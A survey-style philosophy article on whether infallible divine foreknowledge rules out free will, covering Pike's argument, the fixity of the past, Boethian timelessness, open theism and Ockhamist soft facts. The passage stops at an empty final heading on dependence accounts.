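# Divine Foreknowledge, Free Will and Infallible Predictors

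## The argument that a foreknown act cannot be free

Theological fatalism is the view that if some being infallibly foreknows what a person will do, the person does it by necessity and so not freely. Suppose that a being who cannot be wrong believed yesterday that you will do a certain thing tomorrow. Yesterday is past, so you can no longer affect what the being believed, and you cannot make the belief false. It seems to follow that you will do the thing and have no way not to. Philosophers have argued about this since late antiquity, at first because many Christians wanted to hold both that God knows the whole future and that people sin by their own choice. The puzzle also arises without religion, since anyone can ask whether a free act and an infallible forecast of it could exist in the same world. Newcomb's problem in decision theory raises a closely related question.

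The argument concerns libertarian freedom, the kind that causal determinism would rule out. If the laws of nature and the state of the world a century ago together settled that you would eat toast this morning, you did not eat it freely in this sense. The argument is a problem for libertarians, but probably not for people who think a causally determined act can still be free.

It also matters whether the forecaster is inerrant or infallible. An inerrant forecaster is never wrong but could have been, like someone who happens to predict the next day's weather correctly every day for forty years. An infallible forecaster could not hold a false belief in any possible situation, and this is how theologians have usually thought of God.

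### The quick version and its mistake

In book III of *On Free Choice of the Will*, Augustine asks how God can foreknow everything if people sin by will and not by necessity. The encyclopedia entry *Foreknowledge and Freedom, Theological Problem of* gives the passage in English. As Augustine states the problem, if God foreknows that a man will sin, the man must sin, and if he must, his will has no choice about it. So either God does not know the whole future or sin is not voluntary. Neither Augustine nor Boethius accepted this conclusion, though Boethius raises the same difficulty in the sixth century, in book V of the *Consolation of Philosophy*, and bases it on the thought that nothing can deceive God.

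Put that quickly, the reasoning slides between two claims. Write B for "God believes that you will act", A for "you will act", and □ for "necessarily". Infallibility gives only the first of these:

- □(B → A): necessarily, if God believes that you will act, you will act.
- B → □A: if God believes that you will act, then necessarily you will act.

It is necessary that if God foreknows an act, the act will happen, but it does not follow that the act itself is necessary. Similarly, it is necessary that if Jones is a bachelor, he is unmarried, but this does not make him unable to marry. Boethius distinguished these two kinds of necessity, which he called conditional and simple. Aquinas drew the same distinction, and Leibniz later thought it solved the whole problem.

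There is a way to repair the argument. If B itself were necessary in some suitable sense, that necessity might transfer through the conditional to A. B seems to be necessary in one sense because it is past, and nobody can now do anything about what has already happened. This principle is called the fixity of the past. Aristotle remarked that not even God can undo what has happened. The medieval philosopher William of Ockham called this kind of necessity accidental. It differs from logical necessity, since history could have gone differently. On Ockham's account, an event becomes accidentally necessary by happening, and before then the world could go either way.

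### Jones and the lawn

The modern debate began when the American philosopher Nelson Pike carefully set out the repaired argument in *Divine Omniscience and Voluntary Action* (1965). Pike assumes that knowing something entails believing it, that anyone with a false belief would not be God, and that God exists at every moment rather than outside time, so God holds beliefs at particular times.

In Pike's example, Jones mowed his lawn last Saturday afternoon. On these assumptions, God believed eighty years earlier that Jones would do so. Pike argues that Jones could not have refrained, because a power to refrain would have to be one of three powers, and Jones had none of them.

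1. Jones might have had the power to make God's belief false. But "God holds a false belief" is a contradiction, and nobody has the power to do something with a contradictory description.
2. Jones might have had the power to bring it about that God had not held the belief. But God did hold it, and nothing that anyone does on a Saturday can change what someone believed eighty years before.
3. Jones might have had the power to bring it about that the believer was not God. This one sounds odd until one sees that Pike treats "God" as a title, like "president". Had Jones stayed indoors, whoever held the belief would have been mistaken and so would not have qualified for the title. But that person was God eighty years ago, and this too is over and done with.

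Pike admits to having no proof that the list is complete, only to being unable to think of a fourth item.

Leibniz's point about the two kinds of necessity does not answer this version. Pike can allow that Jones's mowing and God's belief were both contingent. Jones's lack of power to refrain is then contingent too, but lack of power is all that "necessity" meant in Augustine's complaint. Saying that God foresaw Jones mowing *freely* does not help either. If God's merely believing that Jones will mow takes away Jones's power to refrain, then a belief that Jones will mow freely would be false, and God has no false beliefs.

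The argument depends on how much of the past is fixed. In *Freedom and Foreknowledge* (1983), John Martin Fischer stated the principle that Pike relies on, which is that nobody ever has the power to act in such a way that the past would have been different. This is stronger than denying that people can cause past events, because it also rules out the view that Jones cannot causally affect God's past beliefs but that, if Jones had refrained, God would have believed something else all along.

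Without some restriction the principle is plainly false. Caesar was assassinated 2,008 years before John Turk Saunders, an early critic of Pike, wrote a paper in 1965. This is a fact about the assassination, but it would not have been one if Saunders had gone fishing instead of writing the paper, as he could have. Philosophers call it a soft fact because it is partly about a later time. That Caesar was assassinated at all is a hard fact, because it is wholly about the past, and nothing Saunders could have done would have changed it. Fischer therefore restricts the principle to hard facts. Pike accepts the distinction but insists that what God believed eighty years ago is as hard a fact as any. No definition of hardness is generally accepted, so for now this claim rests on intuition.

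### Why a friend's forecast is harmless

The theologian Friedrich Schleiermacher observed that we measure the intimacy between two people by how well one can foresee what the other will do, and that we don't think this endangers anyone's freedom. Augustine had made a similar comparison. The comparison suggests that God's foresight need not endanger freedom either.

Pike's answer uses the example of Smith, an ordinary mortal and close friend of Jones, who correctly believed on good evidence that Jones would mow on Saturday. Jones can no more change what Smith believed than what God believed, but Smith's belief could have turned out false. Nathan Rockwood's *Foreknowledge Without Determinism* (2017) explains this with two possible worlds. Smith has the belief in both, but Jones mows in only one, so Smith is wrong in the other. If the believer is infallible, that second world is impossible.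 Garrett Pendergraft's *Nelson Pike's Contribution to the Philosophy of Religion* describes Jones's ability to make Smith wrong as merely unexercised, whereas an ability to make God wrong would be "unexercisable", which looks like no ability at all.

The example also shows why the argument relies on belief rather than knowledge. Knowledge requires being right, and whether Smith was right depended on what Jones did on Saturday. Jones could have deprived Smith of knowledge by not mowing, but he had no power over what Smith believed.

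So the difference between inerrant and infallible matters a great deal, and Rockwood tries to use it against Pike. If "God" is a title, then "God cannot be wrong" may mean only that nobody who is wrong holds the title. The person who holds it might be able to err but never do so. In that case the second world exists after all, and Jones is as free as he was in the Smith case. Fischer thought it theologically implausible that a human being could act so that the person who is God would not have been God. Rockwood replies that if Jones had refrained, this person would have believed something different. The person would then still have been God, but this makes a past belief vary with what Jones does on Saturday, which Fischer's principle forbids, so the reply will satisfy only someone who already doubts the principle.

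### The argument in ten steps

Later writers have tidied Pike's reasoning. The version below follows the February 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* (2004). Suppose the telephone will ring at 9 am tomorrow. Let T be the statement that you will answer it, and suppose that T is true. T seems at first to be a future contingent, a statement about a future event that could still happen or fail to happen. Something is "now-necessary" if it has the kind of necessity that the past has merely because it is past.

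1. Yesterday God infallibly believed T.
2. If something happened in the past, it is now-necessary that it happened.
3. So it is now-necessary that God believed T yesterday.
4. Necessarily, if God believed T yesterday, then T.
5. If one thing is now-necessary, and necessarily a second is true if the first is, then the second is now-necessary too.
6. So T is now-necessary.
7. If T is now-necessary, you cannot do otherwise than answer the telephone at 9 am.
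8. So you cannot do otherwise.
9. If you cannot do otherwise when you act, you do not act freely.
10. So you will not answer the telephone freely.

Philosophers broadly agree that the conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Steps 4 and 7 only spell out definitions. Boethius rejected step 1, the claim about God's past belief, by placing God outside time, and open theists reject it by denying that God has infallible knowledge of what people will freely do. Ockham exempted God's beliefs from step 2, the fixity of the past. Step 5 is the transfer of necessity. Augustine arguably rejected step 9, the principle of alternate possibilities.

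None of the ten steps relies on God's goodness or power. In *The Incoherent Root of Theological Fatalism* (2025), Linda Zagzebski runs the argument with a being known only to be infallible and gets the same result, which she finds bizarre. If a being who had always been right but could have erred one day became infallible, all future events would seem to suddenly become necessary, yet knowing something is not supposed to affect the thing known. Zagzebski takes this as a reason to doubt the fixity of the past, at least as a kind of necessity. The fatalist, she argues, begins with a fixed past and an open future and ends up with no difference between them.

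### The transfer of necessity

Step 5 attracts the fewest objections. In symbols, with □ₜ for "it is fixed as of time t that":

□ₜp, □(p → q), therefore □ₜq.

This means that if p is already fixed, and p could not possibly be true without q, then q is already fixed too. One way to see the appeal is to picture all the possible worlds that share our history up to now. Calling p fixed means that p is true in all of these worlds. If no possible world has p without q, then q must also be true in all of them.

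Looser principles of this sort do fail. In a well-known argument that determinism excludes free will, Peter van Inwagen assumed that if no one has any choice about p, and no one has any choice about whether q is true if p is, then no one has any choice about q. Critics soon found counterexamples. The amended principle, which requires it to be strictly necessary that q is true if p is, appears to have none.

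Fabio Lampert's *Freedom, Omniscience and the Contingent A Priori* (2025) argues against even the amended principle, on the grounds that it proves too much. Lampert states the principle in terms of "having no choice about" something and uses the example of raising a hand, but answering the telephone works as well. Philosophers often use "actually" to refer to this world, the one we are in. If you will answer the telephone, then "you actually answer" is true in every possible world, because even in a world where you let it ring, it is still true that you answer in this one. Smith can know the trivial truth "if you actually answer, you answer" by reasoning alone, without any idea what you will do. Suppose that Smith knew it yesterday.

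Since "You actually answer" is true, it is necessarily true. So you answer in any world where Smith's triviality is true. Nobody can know a falsehood, so necessarily, if Smith knew the triviality yesterday, you answer the telephone. You have no choice about what Smith knew yesterday, so by the transfer principle, you have no choice about answering.

That is absurd. Smith made no prediction and has no special powers. Lampert concludes that the transfer principle is most likely at fault, and that if it fails here, the theological argument cannot rely on it either. Libertarians could still argue against determinism from a narrower principle: if you have no choice about p, and q is true *because of* p, then you have no choice about q. Few theists think that you answer the telephone because God believed you would, so the narrower principle is unlikely to support the theological argument.

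A defender of the transfer principle can still question whether Smith's knowledge is a hard fact. In a world where you let the telephone ring, Smith might sit in the same armchair thinking the same thoughts, but those thoughts would be about that world and not ours, so Smith would not have known the proposition that Smith in fact knew. Lampert replies that the triviality is true however the future turns out, and so does not depend on the future in the way that soft facts do. Jonas Werner, answering Lampert in *Mind*, suggests a different response for open theists. Since they hold that it was not yet determinate what you would do, they can say that some necessary truths are up to us. Lampert holds that this concession already contradicts the transfer principle, because every truth entails every necessary truth. The challenge makes step 5 more doubtful but does not settle that it is false.

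### The sea battle

A much older argument, known as logical fatalism, does not depend on anyone's beliefs about the future. In chapter 9 of *De Interpretatione*, Aristotle considers the statement that there will be a sea battle tomorrow. Suppose the statement was already true yesterday. If yesterday's truths are now fixed, then it is fixed that the statement was true, and so it is fixed that the fleets will fight, whatever the admiral decides. The argument closely follows the ten steps, with "it was true that" in place of "God believed that".

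The argument from past truth has few defenders, of whom Richard Taylor is the best known. Its weak point is the claim that yesterday's truth is fixed. If it was true yesterday that there would be a battle tomorrow, that is a very clear example of a soft fact, because it depends on what the admiral does. Pike doubted that such statements about past truth describe anything that happened yesterday. They may mean only that someone who had guessed "battle" would have been right. A belief is different because it is a state of mind that someone was in on a certain date, which looks like an ordinary fact about the past.

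Susan Haack and William Lane Craig reject this contrast. They argue that the theological argument is the sea battle argument with an unnecessary reference to God, and that it fails for the same reason. To support this, they need to show that an infallible being's belief about tomorrow is no more settled today than the truth of what it believes.

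## Denying that God held a belief in advance: Boethius and open theism

Boethius and the open theists both answer the fatalist by denying that God had a belief yesterday about what you will do tomorrow. If God had no such belief, it does not matter how firmly yesterday's beliefs are settled. But Boethius thought that God knows everything you will ever do, which open theists deny.

### A God outside time

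Boethius described eternity as "the complete possession all at once of illimitable life". Stump and Kretzmann, in *Prophecy, Past Truth, and Eternity* (1991), explain why a perfect being might exist this way. Someone in time no longer has the past and does not yet have the future, so they possess life only a little at a time. A perfect being would not lack any of its life, so it would have no past or future, only a present that never passes. Stump and Kretzmann add that theologians first adopted this view for reasons unconnected with foreknowledge, so it is not just a way to avoid fatalism.

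On this view, all of history is before God's mind at once, and God's knowledge that you answer the telephone is roughly like your knowledge of what is happening in front of you. Watching people cross the street does not make them cross. Aquinas compared God to the centre of a circle, which is present in the same way to every point on the circumference, though the points are separate from one another.

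If God sees all of time "at once", then God's seeing is simultaneous with both the fall of Rome and your telephone call, so Rome seems to fall while you are on the telephone. Stump and Kretzmann avoid this by defining a relation, ET-simultaneity, which holds only between one eternal thing and one temporal thing. Roughly, the two are ET-simultaneous if each is present in its own way, and if an observer in eternity and an observer at that moment in time could each be directly aware of both. With ordinary simultaneity, if A is simultaneous with B and B with C, then A is simultaneous with C. This inference fails for ET-simultaneity because the fall of Rome and your call are both temporal, so they cannot be ET-simultaneous with each other, although each is ET-simultaneous with God's seeing.

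Stump and Kretzmann use this to answer Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century theologian who accepted that foreknown acts are necessary and thought that timelessness made no difference. Edwards argued that if your future acts are present to God, they are as certain as if they were already happening, and so cannot fail to happen. His argument moves from "it is now the case that God knows the sins Tom commits in a hundred years" to "it is now the case that Tom will commit them". That inference works if the knower is in time, but if the knower is eternal, it works only if ET-simultaneity is transitive.

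### Whether eternity is less fixed than the past

Zagzebski's objection does not need any such chain. It replaces the opening of the fatalist argument with a timeless version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in three steps:

1. God timelessly knows that you will answer the telephone.
2. Nobody can now do anything about what is in the timeless realm.
3. So nobody can now do anything about God's timelessly knowing that you will answer.

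The rest of the argument then proceeds as before. The second step is less compelling than the fixity of the past, since everyone has intuitions about being unable to change the past and hardly anyone has intuitions about a timeless realm. But it is not obvious that we have any more control over eternity than over the past.

Katherin Rogers replies that eternity resembles the present rather than the past, and so lacks the past's necessity. You cannot now change what is happening now, but this kind of fixity doesn't threaten freedom. While you are answering the telephone, you cannot also be failing to answer it, yet nobody concludes that you answer unfreely. If God sees your act as we see present acts, the seeing accompanies the act and does not settle it beforehand. This is probably the best reply available to a Boethian, but it relies on the idea that God's knowledge depends on your act,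 and people who put God in time can use that idea too.

Rice (2006), in *Divine omniscience, timelessness, and the power to do otherwise*, asks why anyone should think that the past is fixed. A Boethian needs a reason that does not apply equally to eternity. One natural reason is that the past is real and the future is not. On this view, John can still settle whether the grass gets cut because there is no fact about it yet. But if God timelessly believes that John cuts the grass, that belief is also real and should be just as fixed. Worse, if there is no fact yet about the grass, God cannot yet believe that John cuts it, and a timeless being cannot acquire the belief later. Rice allows that God might escape this second problem by knowing things through direct awareness rather than beliefs, so that the change would be in the world and not in God.

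Another response is that all times are equally real. Balaguer and Chan (2025), in *How We Could Have Libertarian Free Will*, use this view to argue that infallible foreknowledge and libertarian freedom are compatible. If their argument works, though, it is unclear why God would need to be outside time to solve the problem. Craig, in *Omniscience, Tensed Facts, and Divine Eternity*, also sets out a difficulty for timelessness that is unrelated to freedom, namely that only a being located in time can know what time it is now.

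### The stone slab

Peter van Inwagen imagines that God timelessly sees you answer the telephone tomorrow and makes a stone slab appear in a desert three thousand years ago. The slab bears the sentence "You will answer the telephone at 9 am", with your name and tomorrow's date. Van Inwagen calls such a thing a "Freedom-denying Prophetic Object". Even if God is outside time, the slab is in the past. God cannot be mistaken and, we may assume, would not lie, so necessarily, if God inscribed that sentence, you will answer. The fatalist argument can therefore be restated with the slab in place of God's belief yesterday.

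The slab also lets the fatalist avoid the dispute over whether a belief is a hard fact, since the fact that a stone bears certain marks seems as hard as any. In *No (New) Troubles with Ockhamism*, Pendergraft and Coates describe van Inwagen and David Widerker as using this strategy against people who think that God's past beliefs are soft facts.

Christians have a particular reason to worry about infallible predictions made within time. The Gospels report that Jesus told Peter that Peter would deny him three times before morning. Jesus lived in time, so even if God is outside time, an infallible prediction from Jesus would raise the same problem for free will. Some theologians answer that Christ gave up some divine attributes when he became human, and that these might include infallible knowledge of the future.

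Widerker argued that believers in a timeless God must deny that God reveals the future to prophets, that prophesied acts are free, or that the past is fixed. Stump and Kretzmann accept the second option but try to show that it applies to very few acts. Some biblical prophecies are conditional, and others are too vague to fix any particular act. Similarly, the oracle said that Oedipus would kill his father, but not when or where, so Oedipus could have refrained from the fight in which he did it. Stump and Kretzmann concede that a prophecy would remove freedom if it specified an act of will in full detail and the person had an alternative that was not unthinkable. They doubt that the Bible contains such a prophecy and think that a good God would not issue one. Widerker, in *Providence, Eternity, and Human Freedom*, found their defence unsatisfactory.

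Their concession is a bigger problem for their view than it looks. A buried slab that nobody ever reads pushes you towards the telephone no more than God's seeing does. If it removes your freedom anyway, your other acts are free only because God left no record of them. If it does not, a hard fact about the past can coexist with your power to do otherwise. That would mean giving up the fixity of the past, which Stump and Kretzmann regard as intolerable. They can consistently say that God refrains from making slabs, but it would still be odd if your freedom tomorrow depended on whether there is an unread stone in a desert.

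### Nothing yet to know

According to Rhoda's *Foreknowledge and Fatalism*, a free act seems too indefinite to be known until it happens, whether God is in time or outside it. Open theists accept this, or something close to it. They believe in a God who takes risks and can be surprised or disappointed, and they argue that this fits the Bible better than a God who sees the whole future. Their God knows all of the past and present, whatever present causes have already settled, and how likely the rest is. Open theists disagree about why God does not know future free acts.

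One group holds that there is no truth yet about future free actions. A. N. Prior defended this answer in 1962, three years before Pike's paper. Omniscience is standardly defined as knowing every true proposition, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject. If it is not yet true that you will answer the telephone, God can be omniscient without knowing that you will. The answer also requires that God not *believe* that you will, since otherwise the fatalist could argue from a belief that cannot fail to become true. Presumably God would not believe it, because an omniscient being would believe only truths.

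Dale Tuggy holds that future contingents are neither true nor false. Patrick Todd holds that they are all false, and defended this view in his 2021 book *The Open Future*, the subject of a 2025 symposium in the journal *Analytic Philosophy*. In *Précis of The Open Future*, Todd (2025) explains that his argument assumes that only the present exists and that not everything is causally determined. If the present and the laws of nature leave it open whether you will answer, nothing could make it true that you will. On Todd's account of the word "will", "you will answer" is true only if you answer in every future that is still causally possible. You answer in only some of these futures, so "you will answer" is false. "You will not answer" is also false, because it would require that you answer in none of them.

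Todd can say without contradiction that "you will answer" and "you will not answer" are both false, because he denies that the second is the negation of the first. The negation of "you will answer" is "it is not the case that you will answer", which is true. So every statement is still either true or false, and God can know of each future contingent that it is false.

The neither-true-nor-false version has more trouble with omniscience. Suppose we ask God today whether God expects a sea battle tomorrow, and God says no. If a battle breaks out tomorrow, it seems natural to infer that it was true the day before that there would be one. But then an omniscient God must have expected it, and would have to say so tomorrow, contradicting today's answer. Todd and Brian Rabern use this dialogue to argue that anyone who thinks the future is open should reject the inference. MacFarlane, in *Why Future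 Contingents Are Not All False*, replies that God should refuse to answer today's question, because it is not yet settled what God now believes. Todd finds this incoherent. MacFarlane also suggests that omniscience covers only what is determinate, just as Aquinas took omnipotence to cover only what is possible.

### How much ordinary talk Todd has to give up

MacFarlane mainly objects that Todd's view makes nonsense of how people talk about the future. If you said yesterday that there would be a battle today, and there is one, you seem to have been right, but on Todd's view what you said was false. Todd accepts this, and compares his view with that of Trenton Merricks, who denies that composite objects exist and so has to say that "there are five chairs in the room" is always false.

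Probability is a harder problem. A forecaster may think that rain tomorrow is 90% likely, but how can it be likely that it will rain if it is false that it will? Todd distinguishes the probability of rain from the probability of the claim that it will rain. MacFarlane objects that this turns "will probably" into an idiom like "kick the bucket", so that someone could understand both words and still not understand the phrase.

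Todd admits to not knowing how to solve this problem but argues that it isn't unique to the view. Suppose nobody ever offered Curley a bribe, and Curley would have been free to take or refuse one. Many philosophers think it false that Curley would have taken the bribe and also false that Curley would have refused it, yet they may still think it likely that Curley would have taken it. Whatever explains this case might also explain the rain case. Todd adds that MacFarlane is no better off, since it is also strange to be confident of something you regard as neither true nor false.

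In *On the idea that all future tensed contingents are false*, Bigg and Miller attack Todd's argument for that idea. Todd thinks it would be arbitrary if it were a fact that a battle will happen when the present and the laws could equally lead to peace. Bigg and Miller reply that the same reasoning would rule out the battle itself. If a battle does happen tomorrow, today's conditions and the laws will have led to it without making it inevitable, and nobody who accepts indeterminism can object to that.

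They also imagine a world where it is undetermined whether time will continue. If "time stops now" is one of the possible futures, then no event happens in every possible future, so all statements about what will happen are false. They take this to mean that the present is the last moment. If "time stops now" is not one of the possible futures, it is already settled that time will continue. Either way, Todd's account of "will" settles a question that was supposed to be open.

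Todd also argues, more modestly and without relying on arbitrariness, that we should not believe in facts about the undetermined future because we can manage without them. But managing without them involves telling people who correctly predicted the weather that they said something false. Someone who does not already think the future is open is unlikely to accept this just to answer Pike.

### Truths that nobody could know

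William Hasker, Richard Swinburne and van Inwagen accept that it may already be true that you will answer the telephone, and deny only that anyone could know it infallibly. On their view God does not know some truths, so they define omniscience more weakly, as knowing everything that it is possible to know. They use the fatalist argument itself to argue that such knowledge is impossible. If infallible knowledge of an act would make it unfree, nobody can have infallible knowledge of a free act, and lacking it is no defect in God. Critics include Todd and Benjamin Arbour, and Hasker has since revised the view in response to Arbour.

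Swinburne (2017) also argues, in *In Defence of Open Theism*, that because earlier causes do not determine a free act, a belief about the act could be infallible only if the act itself caused the belief. If God held the belief yesterday, the cause would come after its effect. Swinburne thinks this is impossible because a strong enough agent could always still prevent any future event. Your act is therefore not settled until it is over, and before then it cannot have settled anything else. But Swinburne needs this power of prevention to exist "whatever else might be the case at any other time", even if God held an infallible belief yesterday. Someone who believes in foreknowledge can reject this principle about prevention.

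Fischer has suggested that God might infallibly know at least some free acts. People sometimes have good enough evidence to know what a friend will do. God would have this evidence too, and could become certain by combining it with the knowledge that God is never wrong. David Hunt objects that this reasoning is circular, and that for most of the future there is no such evidence yet. Swinburne objects that no evidence could enable God to know what Pike has shown to be unknowable.

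### Prophecy and governing the world

Peter's denial is a problem for open theists as well. They can treat many prophecies as conditional, or as forecasts based on present circumstances, but Jesus's prediction of three denials before morning is very specific. If Jesus was relying on probabilities, he could have been wrong. If Peter's character and situation already left only one outcome, Peter did not deny Jesus freely, at least on that night.

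A more general worry is that a God who does not know what people will do is badly placed to govern the world. Hasker (2009), in *Why Simple Foreknowledge Is Still Useless*, replies that foreknowledge alone would not help. Suppose God foresees that King Saul will disobey, and therefore arranges for David to defeat Goliath and become known as a possible successor. If God sees the whole future at once, God also sees David's victory and God's own part in it. God's decision to arrange the victory is then part of what God foresees, so it must come before the foreknowledge in the order of explanation. It cannot also be based on that foreknowledge, because it would then have to come after it. Hasker notes that this applies equally to a timeless God, so Boethius gains no advantage here.

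Hunt answers that God cannot base an action on foreknowledge of that same action, but can base it on foreknowledge of other events, such as Saul's disobedience. Hunt also argues that knowing what you will do is different from deciding to do it. A time traveller might watch a future self do something appalling, and so know it will happen, without yet intending it. Hasker replies that the traveller may not yet fully appreciate the reasons for the act, whereas God would. He adds that, in any case, the traveller can only go along with a decision already made.

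Hasker seems to be right about the traveller. The point about other events is harder to dismiss, because Hasker's argument assumes that God's foreknowledge as a whole comes either before a decision or after it. If God's knowledge of Saul could explain the decision while the rest of his foreknowledge did not, there would be no circle. But that would be hard to reconcile with the idea that God takes in the whole future at a glance.

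Alexander Pruss tries to show that foreknowledge is enough for prophecy, again using Peter. The explanation risks being circular. God tells Peter about the denial because it will happen, but telling him affects his state of mind and so may help to explain the denial. Pruss suggests that in the courtyard Peter had temporarily forgotten the warning. If differences that people cannot notice never affect what they do, Peter would have denied Jesus with or without the warning, and God can rely on this when deciding to give it. Hasker doubts the principle, since a forgotten conversation can still leave traces in the brain, and Peter remembered the warning straight afterwards. Hasker also argues that God foresees the denial in all its detail, and that the warning explains some of that detail.

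God seems to need to know what Peter *would* do if warned and if not warned. The sixteenth-century theologian Luis de Molina thought that God knows this. He called it middle knowledge because it lies between God's knowledge of necessary truths and God's knowledge of what God has decided to create. It is knowledge of truths of the form "if this person were in these circumstances, the person would freely do that", which are supposed to be contingent but not up to God. God consults them, decides which people and circumstances to create, and so knows all of history without looking ahead. Anyone who thinks there is no fact about what Curley would have done will deny that there are such truths. Robert Adams objects that if such a truth is in place before you exist, it already rules out your doing otherwise. Even if Molina was right, middle knowledge only explains how God could have known yesterday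 that you will answer the telephone. God still believed it yesterday, and middle knowledge by itself does not contradict any premise of the fatalist argument.

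## Denying that God's past belief removes freedom: Ockham, dependence and Augustine

Suppose God believed yesterday that you will answer the telephone tomorrow. Ockham held that such a belief is not yet fixed, so you can still let the telephone ring. Recent philosophers have defended the same conclusion by arguing that God believed it *because* you will answer. Augustine, on one reading, thought that you cannot let it ring, but that you still answer freely.

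### Ockham's soft facts

Ockham noticed that some statements are about the present only in their wording. Alvin Plantinga's *On Ockham's Way Out* (1986) illustrates this with two examples. Once "Paul is seated" is true, "Paul was seated" is necessary from then on. "Paul correctly believes that the sun will rise on 1 January" is also in the present tense, but its truth depends on what happens in January, so "Paul correctly believed that the sun would rise on 1 January" does not become necessary until then. Ockham treated God's beliefs about the future the same way.

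Marilyn Adams revived this answer in 1967, two years after Pike's paper, and tried to define the distinction. On her definition, a statement is at least partly about a time if its truth requires something to happen, or not to happen, at that time. A statement expresses a hard fact about a time if it is not even partly about any later time. God cannot have believed yesterday that you would answer tomorrow unless you do answer tomorrow, so God's belief is a soft fact.

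Unfortunately, the definition leaves no hard facts. Fischer takes the statement that Smith existed yesterday. If it is true, Smith will not come into existence for the first time tomorrow. Smith's existence yesterday therefore requires that something not happen tomorrow, which by this definition makes it partly about tomorrow. The same argument applies to a piece of salt that dissolved yesterday, and to any other past event.

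Even if one could rule out the trick, the definition would count too many statements as hard. One example is "Either Smith knew that Jones would mow, or Jones believed that he would mow." This does not entail that Jones will mow, since he might have believed he would and then changed his mind, so it seems to count as hard. But if Jones had no such belief, the statement is true only because Smith knew that Jones would mow, and whether Smith knew this depends on what Jones does. Philosophers produced many refined definitions in the 1980s, but none won general acceptance.

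Plantinga argues that Ockham's followers don't need a definition of "wholly about the past". "Socrates was wise, and you will answer the telephone tomorrow" is clearly not wholly about the past. It is also plausible that if two statements are true in exactly the same possible worlds, either both are wholly about the past or neither is. If God is infallible, "God believed yesterday that you will answer" entails that you will answer, so it is equivalent to "God believed yesterday that you will answer, and you will answer". Like the statement about Socrates, this longer statement is not wholly about the past, so the shorter one isn't either.

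If this is right, Pike's two main assumptions conflict. Pike needed God's belief to be both infallible and a hard fact, but Plantinga thinks the belief is soft because it is infallible. A merely inerrant God would threaten freedom more, at least if nothing you could do would make that God wrong, because the belief would then be an ordinary hard fact about the past.

The step about equivalent statements may prove too much, though. Suppose that God necessarily decides everything that happens. Then "God decreed yesterday that you will answer" is true in exactly the same worlds as "you will answer", so by the same reasoning the decree is a soft fact and doesn't threaten your freedom, which no libertarian can accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection of this kind by David Hunt.

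### Power over the past

Ockhamists who hold that God's belief is soft still have to explain what Jones could have done about it. According to Finch (2015), in *Ockhamism*, they reply that fatalists conflate changing the past with its being up to someone what the past was like.

To change the past, Jones would have to bring it about that a claim about what God believed eighty years ago was true before Saturday and false afterwards. Nobody can do that, not even God. Plantinga adds that nobody can change the future in this sense either. If Paul will walk out of the door at 9:21 but could stay inside, his staying would not alter the future, because it would then always have been true that he would stay. Jones also need not cause God's belief. Plantinga attributes to him only a counterfactual power: he could have done something such that, if he had done it, God would not have held the belief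 that God in fact held.

Saunders (1966) had already defended this sort of power in *Of God and Freedom*, a reply to Pike. Suppose you decide to skip rather than run, and the laws of nature guarantee that anyone who makes this decision in your circumstances carries it out. Saunders thinks you still have the power to run. If you ran, either you would not have decided to skip or your circumstances would have been different. This assumes that an act can be free even when earlier conditions and the laws of nature guarantee it. Saunders openly accepts that assumption, but libertarians must reject it, so they can't use the example against Pike.

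In Plantinga's own example, a colony of carpenter ants moved into Paul's yard last Saturday, and mowing the lawn this afternoon would destroy it. God wants the colony to survive. Paul will not mow, but if he were going to, God would have foreseen it and kept the ants out. So if Paul were to mow, the ants would never have moved in. This is a backtracking conditional, a statement that if someone were to act differently now, the past would have been different. Plantinga holds that Paul can mow, and concludes that he has counterfactual power even over the ants' arrival, which is clearly a hard fact. By similar reasoning, there could be something you can do such that, if you did it, Abraham would never have existed.

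This leaves almost nothing in the past fixed, so Plantinga suggests a narrower account of which past facts are fixed. A past fact is fixed unless someone can do something that would *by itself* guarantee that it was never a fact. Paul's mowing would not by itself guarantee that the ants stayed away, because God would also have had to keep them out. But the mowing would guarantee that God never believed Paul would leave the lawn alone. The ants' arrival is therefore fixed and God's belief is not, as Ockham wanted.

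It depends, however, on Paul's being able to mow, and Fischer objects that Plantinga simply assumes this ability, which Pike's argument puts in doubt. Philosophers also dispute whether counterfactual power involves causation. De Florio and Frigerio argue in *The costs of Ockhamism* that the view is committed to a form of backward causation.

### Could the same state of mind have been a different belief?

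Fischer has another objection, which does not depend on how anyone defines softness. Caesar's dying 2,008 years before Saunders wrote a paper is a soft fact because the same stabbing would not have fit that description if Saunders had gone fishing instead. Smith's knowing that Jones would mow is soft because the same state of Smith's mind would have been a mistaken belief if Jones had stayed indoors. So God's belief about Jones should be soft only if the same state of God's mind would have been a different belief, or no belief at all, had Jones not mowed. Fischer finds this implausible.

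An Ockhamist could try to accept that the same state of God's mind would have been a different belief if Jones had not mowed. Hilary Putnam argued that what people believe depends partly on their surroundings. If the lakes and oceans had contained some other liquid, the state of mind that is your belief that water is wet would have been a belief about that liquid instead. Similarly, perhaps a state of God's mind was the belief that Jones would mow partly because Jones did mow. Fischer replies that this would seriously weaken God's omniscience, since God's mind would have been in the same state whatever Jones did.

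It seems better to say that if Jones had refrained, God's mind would have been in a different state eighty years earlier. But then God's belief is no longer like the facts about Caesar and Smith, and that likeness was the reason for calling it soft. Even if the belief is a soft fact, Jones might still have no power over it. For example, suppose it was true on Monday that the sun would rise on Wednesday. On Tuesday that is a soft fact about the past, but nobody can do anything about it.

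Critics call the Ockhamist reply ad hoc because a belief that someone held yesterday seems as much a part of the past as an explosion last week. Some philosophers answer that God's mind is unlike ours. William Alston, for instance, suggested that God knows things without having beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that there is little independent reason to adopt these accounts, and that the fatalist could restate the argument with an infallible being who does have ordinary beliefs.

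In his 2024 defence of Ockham, as the encyclopedia reports it, Michael Nelson tries to specify more exactly which part of a belief is soft by separating its content from God's attitude towards it. Whatever you do, God's mind contains both the thought that you will answer the telephone and the thought that you will not. Which of them God affirmed depends on you. The content of the belief is therefore hard, and the affirmation is soft. This lets something in God's mind stay the same whatever you do, without making one state of mind count as two different beliefs. But God's affirming something yesterday also seems to be a past event, and a fatalist will ask why it is any less fixed than the explosion.

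Ockham's answer may also be unavailable to people who think that only the present exists. Finch and Rea argue that a fact is soft because it depends on what happens later, and if only the present exists, there are no later events for it to depend on. They conclude that libertarians must choose between Ockham's answer and this view of time.

### God believed it because you will do it

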